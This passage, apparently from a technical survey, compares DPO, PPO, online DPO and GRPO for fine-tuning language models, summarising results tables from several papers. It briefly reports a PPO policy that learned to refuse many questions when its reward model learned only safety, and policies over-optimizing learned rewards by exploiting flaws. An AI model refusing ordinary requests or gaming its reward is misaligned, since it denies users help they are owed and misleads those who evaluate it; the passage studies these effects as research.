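Xu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company OpenPsi, wanted to know why DPO models led academic benchmarks while the best-known commercial assistants used PPO. Their three-answer example showed how DPO could go wrong in theory, and they also tested both methods on two dialogue datasets and on APPS and CodeContests, two collections of programming problems with test cases.

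PPO needed no reward model for the programming problems because a program received a reward of 10 if it passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. The Allen Institute named a similar method RLVR seven months later. DPO needs pairs of chosen and rejected answers, so for APPS the model wrote five programs per problem, and the tests showed which were correct. If all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset became the chosen answer. Xu and colleagues classify this as iterated DPO. On CodeContests they also tried ordinary DPO, using correct and incorrect solutions from the dataset.

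The APPS scores below are the percentage of problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContests, the model generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten of them, chosen using public tests.

| Code Llama model and test | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, APPS introductory | 30.0 | – | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B, APPS introductory | 33.7 | – | 33.0 | 36.4 |
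| 34B, APPS introductory | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34B, APPS competition level | 3.9 | – | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| 34B, CodeContests | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

Iterated DPO never improved on SFT. PPO made no difference at 7 billion parameters but added 5.8 points at 34 billion on the introductory problems. On CodeContests, PPO also beat AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system that scored 16.4 percent.

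DPO scored zero because the trained model was broken and wrote meaningless fragments of code after one epoch. Its training pairs were off-policy, and a model can represent a right and a wrong program for the same problem very similarly. Razin and colleagues saw the most likelihood displacement in such cases. The learning rate may also have been too high. DPO doesn't always fail at programming, since it gave Phi-4 small gains.

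The APPS result is stronger evidence against DPO because the model wrote the rejected answers and some of the chosen ones. But DPO and PPO used the same checker rather than the same fixed set of pairs. PPO kept generating new programs for up to 16 epochs, while DPO trained for one epoch because longer training made it worse.

### The changes that made PPO work

With a basic version of PPO, Xu and colleagues would have reached the opposite conclusion on APPS. They made three changes:

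- Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.
- A batch of 512 answers instead of 64 averages out more of the noise in each update.
- A moving-average reference model slowly follows the policy during training. The KL penalty then holds the policy near a recent version of itself instead of near the SFT model.

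The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time. The dialogue column shows the average score from a separate reward model on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, with Llama 2 7B as the starting model. The APPS columns are for the 34-billion-parameter model.

| | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | APPS competition level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 |
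| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 |

On dialogue, basic PPO beat DPO, which scored 0.611. On APPS, basic PPO scored less than half as high as the SFT model. Advantage normalization brought it back to about the SFT model's level, and a larger batch then put it clearly ahead. These results support the complaint that PPO takes expertise, and they also make many earlier failures with PPO weak evidence of how well the algorithm can perform.

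Xu and colleagues gave DPO less attention than PPO. They kept DPO's learning rate at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and tried several batch sizes and three values of β. Changing β moved the dialogue score only between 0.597 and 0.611. They selected the PPO checkpoint that did best on validation data but describe no such selection for DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues, who used the safety and dialogue data from this study in their tuning experiments, found that quality dropped sharply from the best DPO run to the one at the 75th percentile. A narrow search could therefore have left DPO well short of its best performance.

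### Dialogue safety and iterated DPO

The second dialogue dataset, SafeRLHF, labels answers for both helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful answer as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and also tried adding SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers. Separate models scored the results. Each cell below gives the percentage of safe answers, followed by helpfulness relative to a published model.

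| Preference pairs and starting model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, Alpaca SFT | 55.4 / −4.19 | 99.5 / +1.69 |
| All pairs, extra SFT on safe answers | 71.8 / −1.62 | 99.6 / +4.47 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8 / +2.46 | 92.6 / +5.88 |
| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer | 95.8 / −2.86 | 94.9 / −8.04 |

PPO did far better than DPO when trained on the full dataset, whichever model it started from. But when trained on the most heavily filtered pairs, DPO was slightly safer and much more helpful. PPO's reward model learned only about safety from those pairs, and the policy learned to refuse many questions. The comparisons in the last two rows are less well matched than the others, because the PPO runs appear to have started from the Alpaca model and the DPO runs from the one with extra SFT.

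In their main results, Xu and colleagues compare the last row for DPO with the first row for PPO. Each method therefore gets data that suited it, which is reasonable for choosing a recipe but doesn't compare the two on the same preference data.

Iterated DPO removed most of the safety gap. In each round, the current model wrote new answers, a reward model labeled them, and the latest policy became the new reference model. The share of safe answers rose from 86.7 percent after one round to 99.7 percent after two and 99.9 percent after three, but helpfulness stayed close to −3, well below PPO's. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, iterated DPO scored 0.678, which closed more than 60 percent of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. Much of ordinary DPO's shortfall in these tests therefore came from a lack of new, labeled answers, which can be supplied without PPO.

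GPT-4 also compared dialogue answers on 100 prompts, preferring PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. The standard error on that 12-point lead is about 8 points, so the lead alone is weak evidence. Human judges also favored PPO, by 45 percent to 29 percent, although they agreed with GPT-4 only 60 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

### A smaller lead on a broad set of tests

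*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used both methods to train the 13-billion-parameter SFT model from the Tülu 2 series on five preference datasets of at most 60,908 pairs each. PPO's reward model was trained on the same pairs, and PPO generated answers to the same prompts, so both methods used the same labeled data.

They used 11 tests, grouped into six categories. The table shows the average over all six and the results in three of them.

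| DPO → PPO | Overall | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 → 57.3 | 42.4 → 46.4 | 56.2 → 54.2 | 92.0 → 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena votes (2023) | 54.7 → 55.9 | 45.9 → 46.4 | 58.5 → 55.8 | 67.3 → 79.4 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 → 57.9 | 44.2 → 45.9 | 60.0 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 → 58.7 | 39.0 → 45.6 | 68.1 → 60.1 | 93.3 → 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 → 62.2 | 45.9 → 47.7 | 69.3 → 71.5 | 91.9 → 91.8 |
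| SFT model, for comparison | 56.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. In their summary, Ivison and colleagues give its largest gains, 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains.

PPO led by an average of 2.9 points in coding, largely because DPO on StackExchange or Nectar made the SFT model worse at coding, while PPO made it slightly better. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data. DPO was better at truthfulness on four of the five datasets, by 8 points on Nectar. But the truthfulness test was TruthfulQA, and Nectar contained questions from it, which may account for some of that difference.

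Reasoning scores averaged 1.3 points higher with PPO than with DPO. PPO models were much more likely to work through a problem step by step, even when the prompt contained no examples of this. Ivison and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the gain.

They tuned the two methods more evenly than Xu and colleagues had. In pilot runs on two of the datasets, they tried three learning rates and three values of β for DPO, and several KL coefficients, batch sizes and training lengths for PPO. Most of the tests have answers that a program can check, so the result depends less on GPT-4's judgment. GPT-4 did judge AlpacaEval, and PPO gained an average of 3.4 points on the newer version of that test.

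Random variation between runs is a bigger concern. The same paper reports two scores for the UltraFeedback PPO setup, 62.2 and 61.7. That difference of 0.5 between two runs of the same recipe is larger than PPO's lead on two of the five datasets. PPO's wins on all five datasets are more convincing than any single difference, because if the methods were equally good, one of them would win all five comparisons only about one time in 16. PPO also led with a different base model, Llama 3 8B, scoring 64.9 to DPO's 64.1.

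### Better data and larger reward models

Before comparing algorithms, Ivison and colleagues trained the same SFT model with DPO on 14 preference datasets. Average scores ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. That 9.5-point range is about eight times PPO's largest lead over DPO on any dataset.

More preference pairs didn't necessarily help. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, scored 58.0, and Anthropic's dialogue dataset, with 158,530, scored 58.1. Answer quality also mattered little, as subsets of UltraFeedback with answers from strong, middling and weak models scored 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. The preference labels and the variety of prompts seemed to matter more. UltraFeedback scored highest when its labels came from averaging GPT-4's scores for separate criteria, 0.7 points more than when they came from GPT-4's single overall score.

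Lambert, a co-author, breaks the improvement into steps in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data added 1.3 points to the SFT model's score. Switching to UltraFeedback added another 2.9, and replacing DPO with PPO added 1.2 more.

How much more data matters than the algorithm depends on which options are compared. Some of the 14 datasets made the model worse, and the 2.9-point gain from switching to UltraFeedback isn't available to developers who already use it. The difference between UltraFeedback's two kinds of labels was about as large as PPO's average lead over DPO. Still, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) supports the emphasis on data. It used DPO throughout and reports that UltraMix, a smaller mixture selected by reward scores and quality, beat larger individual datasets on a range of benchmarks.

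Lambert had heard in private conversations that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5 percent on average. A better reward model might account for the missing gain, so Ivison and colleagues trained larger ones, some on a mix of about 260,000 preference pairs from six datasets. RewardBench measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. "Best of 16" is the improvement when the reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the SFT model.

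| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

All three alternative reward models did better than the original when tested directly, but only one raised the overall average after PPO, by 0.6 points. Most of that gain came from mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter reward model also worked with a weaker KL penalty, which may make tuning easier.

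The larger reward models helped most when the training prompts matched the test. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, a model trained using one of these reward models reached 62 percent on GSM8K, up from 46 percent after SFT. Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO can use such prompts without preference labels. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix didn't improve overall scores. With Llama 3 8B, it reduced the average from 65.8 to 58.9, which was worse than SFT alone.

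### Over-optimization in direct methods

Training against a reward model for too long can make a policy worse. Ivison and colleagues continued their best PPO run for three epochs. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but its IFEval score peaked after half an epoch and its GSM8K score after one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured this effect for RLHF by letting a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of human judges. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimized policies against the second one and tracked the gold score. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score R followed the formula

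$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, then peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls. If a were 3 and b were 1, the peak would come at a KL divergence of about 55, and by about 400 the policy would be no better than the reference model.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that ignores a pair once its margin is large enough. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven values of β and measured the win rate during and after one epoch of training. GPT-4 compared the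 models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 prompts.

Win rates generally rose as a model moved away from its reference model, then declined. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after a quarter of an epoch, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to the problem. DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO stayed closer to the reference model at the same β and showed little or no over-optimization at the largest size, which is consistent with its designers' argument for a finite margin.

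Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as their formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, but not one particular formula.

A developer couldn't have located the peak from the usual training statistics. Neither the DPO loss nor the implied reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was closely related to the win rate. A drop in the probability of the chosen answers wasn't a reliable warning either, because win rates first improved as that probability fell and declined only later. Park and colleagues' length penalty did not remove the problem, so models were exploiting more than length.

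Rafailov and colleagues ran each setting once and measured win rates on 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for a win rate near 50 percent. The pattern is more credible than the individual scores, since it recurred across losses and model sizes and in a check with Gemma 2 2B on dialogue. The study included no PPO runs, so it can't show which method over-optimizes more. But it does expose a weakness in the head-to-head comparisons, because Ivison and colleagues trained DPO for three epochs and published intermediate scores only for PPO. Their final DPO models may have been worse than earlier checkpoints.

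### Later comparisons and larger models

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on GSM8K problems with the same software. At 1.5 billion parameters, one version of GRPO scored 58.0 percent on GSM8K's test problems, compared with 54.4 for SFT and 49.1 for DPO. These are averages over three runs that varied by less than a point, so random variation can't explain GRPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO.

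The lead depended heavily on the task and the implementation. On MATH's harder competition problems, five methods including GRPO scored within 0.54 points of one another. Two other versions of GRPO scored only 39.6 and 5.2 percent on GSM8K. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO beat the best GRPO version by 1.5 points. Some of the GSM8K differences reflected formatting. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7 percent under strict rules for reading answers and 62.9 percent under looser ones.

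Li used one learning rate for all the methods, which may not have suited them equally well. The ranking also changed with model size. SimPO was the worst of the main offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8 percent to DPO's 83.9. Li didn't run GRPO at 3 or 7 billion, so the study doesn't show whether online training would have kept its advantage at those sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs for each method, none of 19 alternatives significantly beat ordinary DPO, which strengthens the case against searching for a better offline loss.

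Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, PPO and REINFORCE on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, using about 7,000 human-labeled preference pairs. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the leave-one-out version of REINFORCE did substantially better than both DPO and PPO with similar preference data and reward models. This result supports online reinforcement learning at 70 billion parameters, but not PPO in particular.

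The reward model also seems to have mattered more in *HelpSteer3-Preference* than in the Allen Institute's experiments. The paper describes RLOO training of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with three reward models. The ArenaHard score rose from 62.4 to 69.8, 80.7 or 87.0, depending on the reward model. The training prompts also differed, and ArenaHard uses a model as the judge, so the reward models may not fully explain these results.

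None of these experiments used models with hundreds of billions of parameters, like the largest of 2024, and their results don't show which method would do better at that scale. Larger models over-optimized less under DPO, which should favor DPO, but PPO's gains over SFT in programming also grew with model size. The matched comparisons are therefore good evidence that PPO can beat offline DPO at 7 to 34 billion parameters, but not that Meta was wrong to choose DPO for Llama 3.

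### The cost of PPO's lead

Ivison and colleagues report that training a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took three days with PPO, plus about 10 hours for the reward model, and 9 hours with DPO. PPO therefore took about nine times as long and scored 1.2 points higher on average. It could have used about 18 times as much compute if DPO ran on the smaller of their two hardware configurations.

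In this setup, more than 95 percent of PPO's training time went into generating answers. Generating them for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 cut a PPO run from 60 hours to 12, but the model then trained on some answers from a slightly earlier version of itself. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, erasing most of PPO's lead over DPO's 61.0. Sampling four answers per prompt, in batches of 256 prompts, recovered half of the drop and took 32 hours.

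A small team with mediocre preference data would have done better to improve the data first, since switching from Anthropic's dialogue pairs to UltraFeedback, with the same training method, gained more than twice as much as switching from DPO to PPO. A team working on programming problems with reliable tests had more reason to use PPO, which made a 34-billion-parameter model substantially better when DPO didn't improve it at all. A large company could also justify PPO more easily, because even an expensive run could cost a small fraction of what pretraining did.

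## Controlled comparisons of fixed and freshly sampled data

In the comparisons by Xu, Fu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, PPO and DPO differed in both their loss and their training data. PPO trained on answers the model had just generated, while DPO mostly trained on a fixed dataset. Either difference could explain PPO's lead. From early 2024, several groups separated the two by also training DPO and related methods on freshly generated answers.

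### How online DPO works

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss and replaces the file of preference pairs with a loop:

1. The current model writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A judge picks the better one. The judge can be another language model, a reward model or a program that checks the result.
3. The training code computes the DPO loss on this pair and updates the model.
4. The updated model writes the answers to the next prompt.

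In practice, each step handles a batch of prompts. The model's weights now affect the loss both through the probabilities in the formula and through the answers the model writes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, use only the first effect and treat the two answers as fixed data, so the loop isn't exactly gradient descent on the DPO loss.

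Running SFT on the chosen answers first, as Rafailov and colleagues did, brings the policy closer to a fixed dataset at the start but can't stop it from drifting away during training. Online DPO avoids both the initial mismatch with the data and the later drift, but it brings back some of the work that DPO saves, because it has to generate answers during training and needs a judge to compare them.

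### Online DPO with an AI judge

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a very small version of a Google language model, and used the much larger PaLM 2-L as the judge. PaLM 2-L saw each pair in both orders, since judges can favor an answer for its position. The offline models learned from the human-labeled pairs in the public datasets. Human raters then compared the best online and offline DPO models:

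| Task | Online DPO wins, percent | Offline DPO wins, percent | Ties, percent | Mean quality, 1 to 5 (online / offline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7 | 7.7 | 28.6 | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 58.6 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 60.3 | 3.8 | 35.9 | 4.41 / 3.57 |

The online versions of IPO and SLiC also beat their offline versions on summaries, by 64.8 to 3.7 percent and 71.4 to 1.6 percent respectively. Offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model fell sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO's kept rising. Online DPO wrote longer answers, but raters also preferred its summaries when lengths were similar.

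These results overstate the benefit of fresh answers, because the labels differed too. When Guo and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with smaller judges, Google's Gemini Pro preferred online DPO to offline DPO much less often:

| Judge used in training | Online DPO's win rate against offline DPO, percent |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 82.1 |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7 |
| PaLM 2-XS, the same size as the policy | 35.8 |

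Human raters scored the model trained with the smallest judge at 3.41, about level with offline DPO at 3.46. But online DPO could still beat offline DPO with a weak judge, winning 59.4 percent of helpfulness comparisons when PaLM 2-S was the policy and PaLM 2-XS was the judge.

Guo and colleagues also trained online DPO with the same reward model that they had used for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Online DPO did better than reinforcement learning, so the DPO loss was not a disadvantage when the reward model was the same. But it won fewer than 30 percent of comparisons with the version of online DPO that used PaLM 2-L directly as the judge, so the quality of the judge mattered a great deal.

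*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed the difference in labels by using one reward model to label all the pairs. Every method received the same number of pairs. The offline pairs came from the SFT model, so they were on-policy when training began. The only difference was whether new answers were sampled as the policy changed. The table shows how often the reward model scored an answer above the reference answer, averaged over three training runs of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

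| Offline → online, percent | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.0 → 77.2 | 82.2 → 90.6 | 77.5 → 96.9 |
| IPO | 68.5 → 83.7 | 81.6 → 94.5 | 90.1 → 94.5 |
| SLiC | 74.0 → 82.6 | 83.6 → 90.3 | 90.1 → 95.0 |

Freshly sampled answers improved results in all nine comparisons, although some offline results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points for offline IPO's helpfulness score. The reward model that labeled the pairs also scored the results. Online training gives a policy more chances to find answers that this model overrates, so the figures may overstate the advantage of the online methods.

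BPO, the method the paper is named after, also replaces the fixed reference model with the model that wrote the current answers. This raised online DPO's score on summaries from 77.2 to 89.5 percent. Even with only one new round of answers and labels, partway through training, BPO scored 80.2 percent on summaries and 89.1 percent on helpfulness, close to online DPO with a fixed reference model. This matters to developers who rely on human annotators, who can't label new answers after every update.

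### Explanations for the gap

In many online experiments, the judge is a reward or preference model trained on the same pairs as the offline policy, so no new human judgments enter training and it is less obvious why fresh answers would help. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested several reasons why the online policy might still do better.

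One study compared training on fixed answers with training on freshly sampled ones, using the IPO loss for both so that only the source of the answers differed. It covered four datasets of summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. A separate "golden" preference model compared the results with a fixed baseline. Because a policy can improve and then decline as it moves away from the SFT model, the study compared the methods at equal KL divergence from that model.

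Online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The gap was widest on summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues searched over settings for the offline runs and used one largely untuned setting for the online runs, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the result. They then tested five explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Result |
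|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of answers | Did not convincingly explain the gap |
| The answers in the fixed data are too poor | Did not convincingly explain the gap |
| The offline policy is worse at telling good answers from bad | It was better at this than the online policy, but wrote worse answers |
| Losses that compare two answers do badly offline | The gap remained with a loss closer to SFT |
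| The models are too small | The gap remained with larger models |

Across the experiments, a model's skill at ranking pairs had little correlation with the quality of its own answers. Offline training teaches a model to rank the two answers in each pair, but the model may usually give an answer that isn't in the pair. On the pencil question, for example, it can correctly give $1.60 a higher implied reward than $4.80 and still usually answer $1.56.

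The first result seems to conflict with the coverage theorem of Song and colleagues, but the theorem describes the worst case and can hold even if wider coverage makes little difference on particular datasets. Tang and colleagues found one change to the data that reliably helped offline training, which was to generate the answers with a model close to the starting policy. This resembles the first stage of an online run.

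In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods by whether they use fresh samples and whether their loss has a negative gradient, meaning that it pushes down the probability of rejected answers. SFT on the chosen answers has neither. Offline DPO has only the negative gradient, while sampling answers and running SFT on the best ones adds only fresh samples. PPO and online DPO have both.

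Some of the experiments used artificial rewards based on answer length, so the true reward was known exactly. In one, shorter answers were always better, but the starting model rarely wrote very short ones. PPO used 64 answers per update but generated up to 256 at a time, so the last update in the largest batches used answers that were three updates old. Even this small delay slowed learning. On more realistic data from AlpacaFarm, stale answers also led to lower rewards for REINFORCE and for a method based on weighted SFT.

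The delay mattered less when PPO reused answers. PPO performed about as well with eight updates on each answer as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to its protection against stale data. Similar reuse initially helped SFT on the best answers, but too much reuse hurt performance.

The negative gradient helped separately from fresh sampling. Offline DPO improved a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm data and Mirstral 7B on UltraFeedback more than SFT on the chosen answers did. Online DPO, which combines fresh sampling with the negative gradient, learned faster and reached better results than offline DPO, PPO or online SFT in the tasks that rewarded short answers. Tajwar and colleagues caution that online DPO won't always beat PPO, and a reward for short answers is very different from ordinary use. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that PPO's advantage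 comes from its loss.

DPO may not be the best loss for fresh answers either. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge score each fresh answer and used the scores as weights in SFT. They report better results than Guo and colleagues' method and online RLHF, both on MT-Bench and with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The improvement may come from the feedback rather than the loss, because scores carry more information than a choice between two answers.

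### Offline, semi-online and online DPO against GRPO

In June 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta and New York University published the most direct comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems and open-ended requests, using DPO at several refresh intervals and online GRPO. Even the offline pairs came from the starting model, which favored fixed data.

The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection, and a program checked each final answer against the known one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard errors in parentheses, and s is the number of updates between refreshes. Math500 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems.

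| | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

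Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain over the starting model. The NuminaMath scores are the most reliable because that test has 1,980 problems. Offline DPO scored 3.2 points below online DPO on NuminaMath, while all the semi-online and online methods were within 0.8 points of one another. AMC23 is too small to distinguish any of the trained models from one another. The standard errors come from sampling 50 solutions to each problem, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

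The semi-online and online DPO runs used newer answers than offline DPO, but they also updated the reference model, while offline DPO kept its original one. The BPO results suggest that updating the reference model can help by itself.

The open-ended experiments avoided this problem by keeping the reference model fixed. Their 1,000 training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the Athene reward model scored the answers. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates and ArenaHard scores, each with two GPT-4 models as judges.

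| | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4 Turbo | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

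Averaged over the four columns, offline DPO scored 42, online GRPO 61 and online DPO 64. Online DPO led GRPO in three columns and trailed it in the fourth, so neither was clearly better. The gap between offline and online training was much larger than on mathematics. One reason may be that offline training reused the same answers on every pass through the prompts, while online training produced new ones. A full run of 1,500 updates, with 32 prompts each, made about 48 passes. Lanchantin and colleagues limited the effect of overfitting by choosing the checkpoint that did best on held-out prompts.

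The refresh interval that worked depended on the task. An interval of 100 updates did as well as any other on mathematics, but it made training unstable on the open-ended prompts, where a full pass through the dataset took only 32 updates.

When online DPO was used on mathematics with a fixed reference model, the model's answers could become extremely short and its accuracy fell. Shorter answers were more often correct early in training, so many preference pairs favored them, and the model learned to shorten its answers too much. Some online DPO runs also diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this by raising epsilon, a small constant that makes the optimizer take smaller steps when gradients are tiny. In all the semi-online and online mathematics runs, including GRPO, the model's choice of next token became much less varied, and adding a penalty for this didn't reliably help.

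Adding a likelihood term, the usual fix for likelihood displacement, made no difference here. The probability of the chosen answers had not fallen much without it.

The source of the reward mattered far more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO with the mathematics checker raised Math500 from 47.4 to 58.7 percent, but online DPO with the Athene reward model on WildChat lowered it to 35.0 percent. Training on both kinds of prompts, each with its own reward, gave 57.3 percent on Math500 and 65.6 percent on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge. The AlpacaEval score was slightly higher than with WildChat training alone. A developer who replaces a learned reward with a checker could therefore see a large gain on mathematics without changing the loss.

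The study limited mathematics answers to 2,048 tokens and didn't prompt the models for a separate stage of reasoning. It therefore can't show whether online DPO would perform as well as GRPO on the much longer reasoning that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce.

### GRPO with two answers per prompt

The similar scores make sense mathematically, because GRPO with two answers to a prompt updates the model in the same direction as online DPO. Suppose the answers have different rewards. Their mean lies halfway between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is half the difference. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the better answer an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the original rewards were. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the two updates are

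$$\text{GRPO: }\tfrac{1}{2}(g_c-g_r)\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\beta\,w\,(g_c-g_r)$$

As before, g_c and g_r are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the better and worse answers, and w is DPO's weight for the pair.

Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the difference in reward, as DPO does. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that when a question has only two possible answers and the group is very large, the advantage depends on which answer has the higher reward and how often the model gives it, but not on how much higher the reward is.

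*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to larger groups whose answers are either right or wrong. If m of K answers are right and n are wrong, the GRPO update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\left(\bar g_{\text{right}}-\bar g_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where the bars mean averages. The difference between these averages is the same as the average difference over every pair of one right and one wrong answer. GRPO therefore behaves like a preference method that uses all the pairs in a group. With two right answers out of eight, it averages over 12 pairs and multiplies the result by 0.43.

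Lanchantin and colleagues paired every right answer with every wrong one and averaged the DPO losses, but the results hardly differed from those with one random pair. Adding the GRPO loss also made no substantial difference.

The two methods still weight the gradients differently. DPO's weight w shrinks as the policy separates the two answers further than the reference model did. At β = 0.1, the factor in front of the gradients starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.012 once the better answer's implied reward is two points higher than the worse answer's. GRPO's factor stays at 0.5, and clipping and a separate KL penalty limit how much the policy changes.

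Two samples are also often too few to include both a right and a wrong answer. They include both 50 percent of the time if the model solves a problem half the time, but only 9.5 percent of the time if it solves the problem 5 percent of the time. With eight samples, the latter figure rises to 34 percent. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that about 10 answers approximate a very large group's update well when the success rate is 50 percent, but that about 70 are needed when it is 5 percent. In the rollout data it analyzes, 44 percent of groups of eight gave no training signal. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, DPO avoided some of this waste by choosing its pair from a larger pool of samples. The computation it saved was in the update, which processed two answers instead of GRPO's eight.

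Other 2026 work combined the DPO and GRPO losses. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) adds preference signals to GRPO. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) adds DPO on a small set of worked solutions, because GRPO learns little from problems that the model rarely solves. Yan, Schwing and Wang ran GRPO on about 46,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For another 128 problems, drawn at random from the same collection, they used a semi-online DPO loss with worked solutions as the chosen answers and the model's own attempts, including correct ones, as the rejected answers.

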